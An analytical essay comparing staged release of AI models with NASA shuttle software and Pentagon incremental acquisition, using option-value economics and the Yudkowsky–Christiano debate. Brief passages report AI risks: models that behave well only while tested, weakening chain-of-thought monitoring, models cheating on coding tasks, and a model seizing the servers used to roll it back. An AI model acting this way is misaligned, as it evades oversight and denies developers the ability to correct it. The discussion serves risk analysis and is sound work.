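Using knowledge from 30 years of flights, NASA's risk analysts estimated that the first flight had a 1 in 600 chance of a software error destroying the shuttle during ascent and the ejection seats failing to save the crew. For STS-133, one of the last flights, they put the risk of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400. Orr takes both figures from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2011). Since later crews had no ejection seats, the software itself probably improved by more than the difference between the two figures.

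The risk of losing the shuttle from any cause fell by a similar proportion, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. A later study, also titled *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), found that the overall risk changed in steps and sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. NASA still had to act on its experience to make the shuttle safer.

The flights alone could not have confirmed the software estimates. Even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 600 per flight, there would have been about an 80% chance of completing 135 flights without a software disaster. A clean record of that length rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk higher than about 1 in 45 per flight. The National Research Council noted that testing software for long enough to show that it fails less than once in ten million hours would take far longer than the software's useful life. NASA therefore also had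 to rely on evidence about how IBM built and checked the software.

It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from working in increments, because nobody built a second PASS with the same money and staff under a different method. Rockwell's backup is a poor comparison because it did much less and never controlled a flight. The programme also had separate testers, realistic simulators, highly trained pilots and long-serving staff, any of which could have made a large difference. A team that copied only the annual increments would have little reason to expect the same results.

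The record gives stronger evidence about particular decisions, where the sequence of events is clear. In August 1984, NASA could tell without a controlled experiment that postponing STS-41D was worthwhile. A test had shown that the shuttle might fail to release its boosters, the crew had not yet left, and two days were enough to fix the software.

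## What the Pentagon learned from buying weapons in increments

The US Defense Department came to prefer buying in increments, first for software and then for nearly everything else. It did so even though it buys some equipment by the thousand and sends it to bases and ships around the world, where replacing a faulty version is slow and expensive. NASA, by contrast, had a handful of shuttles and could ground any of them while it fixed the software.

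### From one pass to several

In the 1980s the Defense Department's software standard, DoD-Std-2167, required contractors to follow the waterfall method and complete documents at every stage. The standard's principal author later regretted this. According to *Iterative and Incremental Development*, this person had asked around and read the literature, found the waterfall recommended everywhere, and had never heard of iterative development. By then IBM had used iterative development on the shuttle's software and on a submarine system for the Navy.

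In October 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged it to change course by building a minimal version of a system, putting it into actual use, and then adding functions according to the priorities that emerged. The task force, led by the software engineer Fred Brooks, thought that modern systems were "too complex for the mind of man to foresee all the ramifications". The most common mistake was to ask for too many functions, which made a system large and slow in ways that became evident only late in the design. IBM had the same trouble when the shuttle's ascent program would not fit into memory.

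It called this the "simplest, safest, and even fastest" way to develop a complex system. In context, "safest" means most likely to produce a system that works, and has little to do with whether anyone might be hurt. AI developers who defend releasing models in steps usually mean that doing so reduces the chance of harm, and the 1987 recommendation does little to support that claim.

The department revised its standard in February 1988. The new version, 2167A, was meant to let contractors choose their own methods, but it kept the sequence of documents, and many readers took this to mean that the department still preferred the waterfall. In June 1994 another Defense Science Board task force told the department to manage its programmes by iterative development. Mil-Std-498 replaced 2167A that December. It described software as a series of "builds" and allowed a team to leave some requirements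 undefined until the last one.

In 2000 the department extended the approach to equipment of all kinds. Under its new policy, evolutionary acquisition, a programme would field a useful first version based on proven technology and plan to add increments later. The aim was to get useful capability to users "as rapidly as possible" (policy quoted in Dillard and Ford, 2007, *From Amorphous to Defined*). The department had reason to hurry because its programmes were taking almost a decade to get a first version to troops.

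That figure comes from a September 2000 workshop on the policy, described in *Spiral Development and Evolutionary Acquisition* (Hansen, Foreman and colleagues, 2001). About 60 people attended, but none came from the organisations that would receive the systems, although the method depends on learning from users. Speakers mentioned many systems that teams had built this way, but described only one in enough detail to show how the method had worked. The participants made 32 recommendations, including new kinds of contract and further study to validate the approach, which the department had already chosen.

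### Spiral and incremental development

At first, officials could not agree on what "spiral development" meant. The Pentagon had borrowed the term from the software engineer Barry Boehm, and in 2000 used it to mean repeated loops of designing, building and testing within a single increment. Pete Aldridge, the department's acquisition chief, later had to send the services a memo acknowledging "some confusion" about the term, Inside Defense reported.

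An instruction of May 2003 tried to settle the matter by defining two forms of evolutionary acquisition:

- In incremental development, the department knows at the start what the finished system must do, and reaches that end state over several increments.
- In spiral development, the department knows what capability it wants but not what the finished system must do. The requirements for later increments depend on feedback from users and on how the technology matures.

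For example, an army using incremental development might want a radio that reaches 50 kilometres and accept a first version that reaches 20. If it wanted soldiers to find each other in smoke, but did not know whether radio, sound or heat would work best, it would need spiral development. The department preferred the spiral approach.

Congress had also written a stricter definition into law. A spiral development programme had to proceed in discrete phases, each producing prototypes fit for field use. It could not move to acquisition until it met specific performance parameters, including "measurable exit criteria". This requirement resembles the clear measure of success that Gilb wanted for every step. Dillard and Ford also point out that every spiral eventually turns into a defined increment, because somebody has to decide what the next version must do.

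A series of AI models looks much more like spiral development than incremental development. No developer has a complete list of what the last model should be able to do, and each version changes what people want from the next. But the department expected to know what each increment contained before fielding it, because each had its own performance values. An AI developer can also set targets for a new model, but training produces abilities that nobody asked for. The developer has to look for these in the finished model, and exit criteria can cover only the ones someone thought to measure.

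### What changed in 2008

In December 2008 the Department of Defense replaced its 2003 instruction with a new one, *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2008). Evolutionary acquisition remained the preferred strategy, but the section on it no longer divided it into spiral and incremental forms. It described a single process in which every increment had to depend on "available mature technology". If the technology was not ready, the programme had to keep developing it and build prototypes of the system or its main parts before the increment could begin.

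The new instruction still called for iteration. It described the technology development phase as "an iterative process", in which engineers would test whether a technology worked while users refined what they wanted from it. But this phase came before the department committed to engineering and manufacturing the increment. The 2003 rules had spread open-ended learning across fielded versions, and the new instruction moved most of it to prototypes, where a failure would leave far less equipment to fix. IBM used simulators before the first shuttle flight for much the same reason.

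It is doubtful how closely programmes followed any of these rules. In a 2026 report on waste, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still found that "slow, linear development approaches persist" in weapons buying. According to a summary of GAO's findings by the legislative news site Legis1, a major programme is expected to take more than 12 years to deliver its first capability. The 2000 and 2026 figures may cover different sets of programmes, but they give no sign that a quarter of a century of preferring increments made weapons arrive sooner. It is also hard to judge the method by the department's overall results, because many programmes may never have used it.

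### The 75% figure

Advocates of iteration criticised the old method using a $37 billion review, cited by Larman and Basili, in which 75% of military software projects failed or were never used and only 2% were used without extensive modification. Larman and Basili's source is a 1999 conference paper by Jarzombek, apparently Lt. Col. Joe Jarzombek, whom The Journal of Defense Software Engineering's *Software Acquisition* (1999) lists as the director of a defence programme on embedded computers.

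But the percentages are at least 20 years older than the paper. They match those in GAO's *Contracting For Computer Software Development* (1979), which traced what the government got from nine contracts worth $6.8 million in total.

| | Nine contracts, 1979 | Military sample, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $6.8 million | $37 billion |
| Never delivered, or never successfully used | 76% | 75% |
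| Changed, reworked or later abandoned | 22% | 23% (the remainder) |
| Usable as delivered | under 2% | 2% |

It is much more likely that someone attached the old percentages to a new total than that a second study, covering more than 5,000 times as much money, found almost the same split. Brad Cox had quoted the old percentages in a 1986 book on programming, and jfoster (1992), posting to an online discussion from British Telecom, was already correcting a version with two of the figures swapped.

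The 1979 audit cannot support any general failure rate. GAO warned that its nine cases should not be taken as representative, since several had come to its attention because they were failures. The audit also excluded software for weapons systems, so its figures are a particularly poor guide to military projects. Better evidence in the same audit suggests that agencies rarely paid for software they never used. Of the 112 federal project officers who answered GAO's question about this, 87 said it was very rare or never happened, and none called it very common.

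GAO recommended that agencies define their requirements properly and approve each phase of a contract before the next one began. This approach was not iterative either, so a statistic that people quote against the waterfall probably comes from auditors who wanted agencies to follow a similar process more strictly.

A later estimate with a clearer origin comes from GAO, which found in 2004 that the department might have spent as much as $8 billion in a single year reworking software because of quality problems, according to Washington Technology's *Defense may have wasted $8 billion on bad software* (2004). This is good evidence that military software was in trouble, but it does not compare development methods.

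### The cost of putting work off

John Dillard had helped manage two Army missile programmes before moving to the Naval Postgraduate School, where he and the engineer David Ford examined evolutionary acquisition in 2007. They agreed that it reduces one kind of risk, because a team that attempts less, using technology that already works, is more likely to deliver its first version on time. But the remaining work still has to be done, and putting it off creates new risks.

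Several increments may be in development at once and compete for the same managers. Each needs its own contracts, reviews and tests, and engineers may have to redo work from an earlier version. The services also end up with a mix of versions, which complicates training and spare parts and makes failures harder to diagnose. Dillard and Ford objected to GAO's repeated use of commercial vehicles as a model. A car company can release a new version every year and leave its customers to maintain the old ones, but the army is its own customer and has to maintain them all.

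Dillard and Ford built a computer simulation to compare development in increments with development in a single step. The incremental programme delivered its first version earlier, but took longer and cost more to meet all the requirements. As an invented example, a single-step programme might give soldiers a radio with all ten of its functions in year six, while an incremental programme might give them four functions in year three but not all ten until year eight.

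The simulation's results follow from the costs built into it, so it is weaker evidence than a record of real programmes would be. It also measures both methods against the same final requirements. If soldiers who used the first four functions found that they did not need three of the others, the single-step programme would have finished on schedule but built the wrong radio. The Defense Science Board had recommended early use because it expected requirements to be wrong. Dillard and Ford recognised this benefit of early use, and their argument about extra cost is strongest when the requirements are known at the start.

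Their two case studies do not settle the question. The Army developed the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) in increments, on budget and on schedule. It developed Javelin, an anti-tank missile, in a single step and went well over both budget and schedule. But ATACMS started with mature technology and Javelin did not, which could explain most of the difference. If so, the 2008 instruction was right to require mature technology, and the number of increments mattered less.

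It also matters which parts of a system a programme postpones, as Boehm and Jo Ann Lane discussed in the Systems Engineering Research Center's *DoD Systems Engineering and Management Implications for Evolutionary Acquisition* (2010). Starting with the easiest parts makes sense when the aim is to get something working quickly, but in a system meant to last, it is likely to produce a design that engineers cannot later make very safe or secure. Managers have a reason to do it anyway, because early progress on the easy parts looks good. AI developers face a similar temptation to improve a model's abilities first and leave its safeguards to a later version.

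Dillard and Ford thought incremental development suited some products better than others. The best candidates are easy to change, cost almost nothing to copy, need little maintenance and are useful even if they only partly meet a requirement. The worst are hard to change, have to keep a crew alive, or must fully meet a vital requirement. Nearly all of the shuttle software's early iterations stayed on the ground, so it is not a clear exception, even though a crew's lives depended on it.

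AI models have some features from each list. They cost very little to copy, and a translation model that makes some mistakes is still useful. But a safeguard against helping people build biological weapons has to work almost every time. Publishing a model's weights can also turn a good candidate for incremental release into a poor one, because the developer cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

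### Ten thousand headsets

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System is a headset meant to show soldiers maps, night vision and other information. Since 2018 the Army has tried three times to acquire it, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. It bought nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions. According to Legis1, these units do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, although the Army may use some for testing.

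The budget process helps explain why a programme would buy so many units of a version that did not work well enough. Programmes have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, and if a manager does not commit money quickly, it may go to another programme. GAO found that officials often measure success by how much money they have spent.

Dillard and Ford describe a change to the design of the Army's ATACMS missile, made after production had begun, that caused a missile to fail. The Army had to refit missiles it had already produced, at considerable expense. A repair had likewise introduced the fault that stopped the first shuttle launch. Dillard and Ford conclude that someone must keep control of the exact design of every version.

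In both programmes, the Army could learn from the early units, but most of the cost came from the units it bought later. Suppose one soldier in 20 would run into a particular fault in a headset. A trial with 100 soldiers would have a better than 99% chance of revealing it. The Army would learn almost nothing more about the fault by buying another 9,900 headsets, but it would have 100 times as many to repair or put away.

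A small trial is much less likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault would affect only one soldier in 5,000, the trial would have about a 2% chance of revealing it, while giving headsets to 10,000 soldiers would raise the chance to about 86%. This is an argument for wide release, and it also applies to AI models with millions of users. But it does little to excuse the headset purchase, because a headset that fails to meet soldiers' needs has a common fault, which a modest trial should have exposed.

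The Army can at least put the headsets into storage, which an AI developer cannot do with weights that people have downloaded.

### New AI models within 30 days

The department has meanwhile grown more in favour of changing software constantly. *Software is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), written for the Defense Innovation Board, another panel of advisers, described the ability to "continuously improve" software as central to national defence. In November 2025 the department issued a policy memo meant to overhaul its acquisition system and make it more flexible.

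The department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued a separate strategy for AI on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department's chief AI office to work out a schedule with AI companies so that the military can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the 30-day target is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. This gives companies a strong reason to make such fast deployment possible, though it does not oblige every unit to switch models within a month. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

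Parts of the 2026 strategy resemble what the 1987 task force proposed. Hegseth wanted the department to give AI to operators, gather feedback "within days not years" and send out updates quickly. But the 2008 instruction made each increment wait for mature technology, while the 2026 strategy treats waiting as the main danger. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, so "imperfect alignment" could mean AI systems that depart from their operators' intentions, or just offices that have not agreed on a plan.

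There is a reasonable case for moving quickly. A newer model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, and not updating leaves known faults in place. The 30 days start when the public gets access, so the department would not be a model's first user. A month of public use should expose many common faults.

Public use will be less informative about how a model behaves in military work. One of the strategy's projects would develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Members of the public do not use models for such work, so their complaints will not reveal problems with it. The department would have to find those through its own tests or use. It plans to base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Heavy use shows that people find a system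 helpful, but gives little warning of a rare and serious error.

The unclassified strategy sets no conditions for going back to an earlier model. It does require modular designs, which let the department replace one component without rebuilding the rest. These should make rollback easier, but rollback would not undo an attack that commanders had already carried out on a new model's advice.

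## The theory of learning by release when a mistake cannot be undone

Waiting can have value, though the Pentagon's 2026 strategy for AI treats it mainly as a drawback. In the 1970s, economists thinking about wild land worked out how to calculate that value. Once a power company has dammed a valley, nobody can restore it, but a government that leaves the valley alone this year can still approve the dam next year.

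Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry gives an untouched valley extra value whenever the government expects to learn more about its worth. Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

Suppose a dam would be worth 10, while the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. The valley is worth 8 on average, so the dam looks better. But a year's study, at a cost of 1, would reveal the valley's value. The government could then keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam if it is worth 0. That averages 13, or 12 after paying for the study, compared with 10 for building now. If the government built the dam first, it could not use the study's result, because it could not restore the valley.

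Someone who waits for the facts can choose the better option in each case, while someone who commits now must choose the one that is better on average. If A and B are the values of the two options and E is an average over everything that might be true, E[max(A, B)] is never smaller than max(E[A], E[B]). This doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, so even a government that cared only about averages should wait if the study is cheap enough.

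The OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy, calls the value of this information "quasi-option value". It arises only when the decision-maker faces uncertainty, cannot reverse the act and has a chance to learn more. Without that chance, delay only postpones the same risk. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argued that investors should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the value of the information they would gain by waiting.

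The original proofs of the effect covered only choices that were all or nothing, or whose benefits rose in proportion to their scale. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up something now for more later. Publishing a model's weights is close to the original all-or-nothing case. Access to a hosted model can be expanded by degrees, so the theory gives less guidance on how many customers should have it.

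### A worked example

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a developer can withdraw a release. A model yields 1 unit of benefit in each of 10 periods. There is a 5% chance that it is flawed. A flawed model also does 10 units of harm in each period of use, a net loss of 9 per period. The developer can release the model at once or spend the first period on a trial. The trial yields no benefit, but it has a 60% chance of catching a flaw if there is one. A model that fails the trial is never released.

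Suppose first that the developer can withdraw a flawed model after one period. If the developer releases the model at once, a sound model earns 10 and a flawed one loses 9 before it is withdrawn. The average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 9, or 9.05. If the developer runs the trial first, a sound model has nine periods left and earns 9. The chance that the model is flawed and the trial misses the flaw is 2%, and the loss is again 9. The average is 0.95 × 9 − 0.02 × 9, or 8.37.

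Suppose the developer publishes the weights and can never withdraw the model. A flawed model released at once loses 9 in each of the ten periods, so the average falls to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5.0. A flawed model that passes the trial loses 9 in each of the remaining nine periods, or 81 in total, and the average is 0.95 × 9 − 0.02 × 81, or 6.93.

| | Release at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
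| Developer can withdraw after one period | 9.05 | 8.37 |
| Developer can never withdraw | 5.0 | 6.93 |

If the release can be withdrawn quickly, even a perfect trial would not be worthwhile, because it would raise the value of testing first only to 8.55, which is less than the value of releasing immediately. If it cannot, the trial is worthwhile once it catches more than about 12% of flaws. Bernanke's rule gives the same threshold. Delaying release by one period forgoes 0.5, the average net benefit of one period of use. A perfect trial's information would be worth 4.05, because it would prevent a loss of 81 in 5% of cases. The threshold is 0.5 divided by 4.05, or about 12%.

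The information from the 60% trial is worth 2.43. Subtracting 0.5 for the delay leaves 1.93, the margin by which the trial beats immediate release. Economists have called both kinds of figure "option value", and Traeger (2014) explains the difference in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait (here 2.43). The option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in finance is the net value of waiting (1.93).

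The result does not depend on the chance of a flaw being exactly 5%, which no real developer would know. If the developer can never withdraw the model, the trial is worth running whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 1.7%. If it can withdraw the model after one period, the chance has to be almost 16%.

The developer also has to notice the flaw. If finding it and withdrawing the model takes four periods, the trial does slightly better, at 7.83 to 7.70, even though the withdrawal works perfectly. A hosted model with a slow-moving or well-hidden flaw can therefore need the same caution as an open one.

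### What the example leaves out

The example has only one model, so it leaves out what the developer learns from a release about the next model, which is the benefit advocates of iterative release care about most. Those lessons would have to be worth more than 1.93 units to reverse the result for a model that the developer can never withdraw. But the trial usually only delays them, because in 97% of cases the developer still releases the model one period later and learns much the same things.

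The invented trial also never rejects a sound model, but a real one might. If a trial rejected more than about 23% of sound models, the developer would do better to skip it.

Delay may do more harm than the loss of one period's benefits. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI. A hospital could use a new model to find security holes in its computers before an attacker with a different model does. In the example, the loss from waiting would have to be about five times as large before the trial stopped being worthwhile. A loss that large is possible during a wave of attacks, but it would be a reason to give the model to hospitals first, and a much weaker reason to publish its weights.

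The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses, which a company might not do. If a company earns all the benefits and strangers suffer all the harm, it compares 10 units of benefit from immediate release with less than 9 from testing first, so it will release immediately even if it can never withdraw the model.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by hosting the model for a tenth of its users in the first period, then publishing the weights if nothing goes wrong. If this pilot catches 60% of flaws, as the trial does, the plan is worth 6.98, hardly more than the trial. If real users expose 90% of flaws, it is worth about 8.2. This is the most favourable case for learning by release, because users find faults that the laboratory would miss, and they find them while the developer can still stop.

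### The case for learning from the current model

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI defended what it calls iterative deployment. The statement contrasts two ways developers might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual work as well as a person. If AGI arrived in a sudden leap, developers could only practise for that moment and treat weaker systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially withholding its language model GPT-2. The company had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

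OpenAI expected release to teach it about misuse and to give society time to adapt, but it cautioned that lessons from earlier models would be "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users or release only things made with the model's help. It also thought that, before sharing weights widely, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify them. These precautions fit the worked example fairly well because they involve more caution when a developer is less able to take a model back.

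Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof the statement seemed to set. He thought it favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In the example, that standard would wrongly favour release, because a 5% chance of a flaw is far from incontrovertible evidence but almost three times the level at which a developer that cannot withdraw its model should test first.

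Whether progress is continuous also matters less than OpenAI's statement suggests. If each model closely resembles the next, a developer can learn a lot about the next model by releasing the current one, but it still cannot take back published weights.

### The case that there is only one try

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a class of risks that people cannot manage by trial and error. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world war could be an "endurable" disaster, because humanity could eventually rebuild. An existential risk is both global and "terminal", meaning it would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

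People learned to manage car accidents and epidemics by living through many of them. Bostrom wrote that with an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before it happens. His list of such dangers included a badly programmed superintelligence.

Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that people can learn from smaller events, as when impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a big one. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. Much of the later argument about AI concerns whether failures in today's models provide similar evidence about the risk of much larger ones.

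Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They compare building it to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot go and repair.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the fullest version of the comparison ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had foreseen that it might need repairs, so they had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to maintain the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they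 never regained contact.

Yudkowsky argues that the ability to send updates made the probe easier to fix, but engineers still could not physically reach it. Once an error broke the update system, they could not use it to send a fix. Rolling back a hosted AI model has a similar weakness, because it works only while the developer controls the servers. Rollback is therefore a good way to deal with a model that gives bad medical advice, but it would not work on a model that can take control of the servers.

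His second example is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but a vacuum chamber on Earth could not reproduce those 11 months of weightlessness.

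Yudkowsky thinks AI developers have a worse version of this problem. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and a system that reasons well may behave differently once it is strong enough to do so. In his analogy, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can safely trust them with a billion. On this view, gradual progress doesn't help much either, just as fighting many battles against Germany in 1940 didn't let France start the war again after losing it.

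These cases show that careful people can fail at a project they get to try only once, but not how often that happens. Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked for years, and the shuttle's first flight to orbit brought its crew home. Yudkowsky accepts that good science is why Mars Observer came so close. His pessimism about AI therefore rests on the claim that developers understand their models much less well than NASA understood its probes. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly agrees. He wrote that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise (how they apply what they learned to new situations) and that large training runs are experiments with sometimes surprising results.

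### What weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be irreversible. But he said Eliezer Yudkowsky often confused this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment before then. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures with weaker systems.

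Christiano gave several reasons. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so they do not have to train a weak system and then trust it to stay safe after a huge jump in intelligence. They can study deception in systems that are not yet dangerous. He doubted that a system could conceal most of its abilities while waiting for a chance to act, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

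Yudkowsky now rejects the claim that earlier experience teaches nothing. He wrote that NASA had learned from previous probes, but not enough. In the discussion under his essay, Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, called the remaining disagreement quantitative. Marks thought the value of preparing with weaker systems would depend on how much time people had with them, how well they used that time, and how closely those systems resembled the dangerous ones.

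Christiano's argument only partly supports OpenAI's. He was defending research on weaker systems, and a developer can do much of that research without releasing the systems to the public. In a laboratory, for example, it can train a model to deceive, much as IBM's testers simulated engine failures.

Christiano also conceded that companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, which counts against relying on the market. Engineers usually solve a problem because their product doesn't work until they do, but he thought reality would not "force us" to solve alignment until too late. A company could get excellent feedback from millions of customers and use it to make a more popular model with the same underlying problem.

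### How large the steps are

Much of this disagreement is about how different the next system will be. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, on MIRI's website, asked what OpenAI meant by "continuous". In AI forecasting, the word usually means that progress follows the trend in past data. A smooth trend can still be so steep that two models released a year apart have little in common. Christiano expects gradual progress but also little time between weak systems and very strong ones.

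In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI had already gone through several abrupt changes and that OpenAI's assumption was far too strong. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expected "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years. He called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He still wanted developers to work iteratively, but on building up safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had taken the more familiar view that pausing a model in limited internal use "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

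A small improvement in ability can also have large consequences. In the hypothetical hospital records case, version 4 might have been only slightly better than version 3 at most computer security tasks. If that improvement let it break into the system when version 3 could not, experience with version 3 would have given little warning of the theft.

### Whether errors show early

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list several warning signs from AI, including models that cheated on coding problems. But they doubt that developers know how to interpret such signs or what to do about them.

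*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* uses the Titan submersible as its main comparison. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors to warn of damage. In 2018 the company's director of marine operations objected that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail in milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. OceanGate kept diving, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

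The Titan accident is better evidence that a company can ignore a warning than that nobody could have understood it. Outside experts had also warned OceanGate about its approach years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that those experts worked in a mature field, and argue that AI has no comparable body of knowledge. If so, more measurements will not help much until researchers have a better theory for interpreting them.

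The shuttle programme found its dangerous software errors on the ground before they killed anyone. Unlike that software, however, a capable AI model may recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. Developers can look for this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing".

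The value of waiting also depends on whether a trial can detect the flaw. If it cannot, delaying a release that nobody can withdraw lowers the release's value from 5.0 to 4.5 in the example. So someone who thinks tests are useless cannot use Arrow and Fisher's argument for a short delay. They would have to argue that the expected harm is too great to release the model at all, which is true in the example once the chance of a flaw exceeds 10%. Yudkowsky takes this kind of position, since he thinks nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

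### Whether the harm stays limited

Even a perfect rollback leaves the harm from the first period in place. In the example, that harm was 10 units, which the developer could accept in exchange for releasing sooner. If it were more than about 33 units, the developer should run the trial first, even though it could withdraw the model after one period. OpenAI listed possible failures ranging from harm to one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Its argument for learning by release is strong when the failure would harm one person, but very weak when the loss would be irrecoverable.

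If a developer releases ten models in succession, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%. If the lessons from each release halve the risk from the next, the total falls to about 2%. But each new model is also more powerful, and if that raises the risk as much as the lessons reduce it, the total stays at almost 10%. Christiano and Marks expect work on weaker systems to reduce the danger substantially. Yudkowsky expects the most powerful systems to differ so much from earlier ones that the lessons will not be enough. In its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Lawfare listed what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions they had not settled.

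## Staged releases of AI models from GPT-2 to 2026

AI developers have released models in stages since 2019, so there is some evidence of how much one stage teaches them about the next. They have staged releases by strength, putting out a weak version first and stronger ones later, and by audience, giving the full model to a few chosen users before everyone else.

A developer that releases a weaker version of a model to everyone may see how strangers misuse it, but has to guess what they would do with the stronger one. Giving the stronger model only to selected users lets the developer learn about that model directly, but from people who are unlikely to attack anyone with it.

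### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The model came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (weights) to 1.5 billion. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest in February and the others in May, August and November.

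Some outsiders could study the larger models earlier. OpenAI gave four research partners either a copy of the model under a legal agreement or a secure way to generate text with it, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In May, OpenAI also published sample text from all four model sizes to help researchers build tools for detecting machine-written text.

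One partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The second-largest model scored 6.72 out of 10 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the largest model. This result from the trial clearly influenced the decision, although a credibility score is only a rough measure of the risk OpenAI had feared, that GPT-2 would make disinformation campaigns cheaper.

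Other results were less reassuring. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the same August post that announced the release of the second-largest model, OpenAI said that findings like this made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda.

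Detection of generated text was also disappointing. In August OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but by November its own detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text. If that detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website that screened a million human-written posts would flag 50,000 of them.

OpenAI went ahead largely because it had seen almost no misuse. On the online forums it monitored, some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam, but OpenAI found nobody writing code to do it. The people discussing it also seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe. The lack of misuse on the forums was therefore decent evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about the people best able to misuse the model. It also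 covered only the smaller versions, since the largest was not yet out.

The smaller versions were mostly a good guide to the largest. OpenAI's tests for gender, racial and religious bias found no significant difference between the two largest models, but the largest responded more readily to a language that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. That change was harmless, but a developer relying on the smaller model would have missed it.

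OpenAI applied what it learned from GPT-2's staged release to a detector, better documentation and the decision to continue. It had already built the models when the first stage began, so the lessons didn't change them. The release was staged but not iterative, whereas IBM's programmers rewrote the shuttle software between versions.

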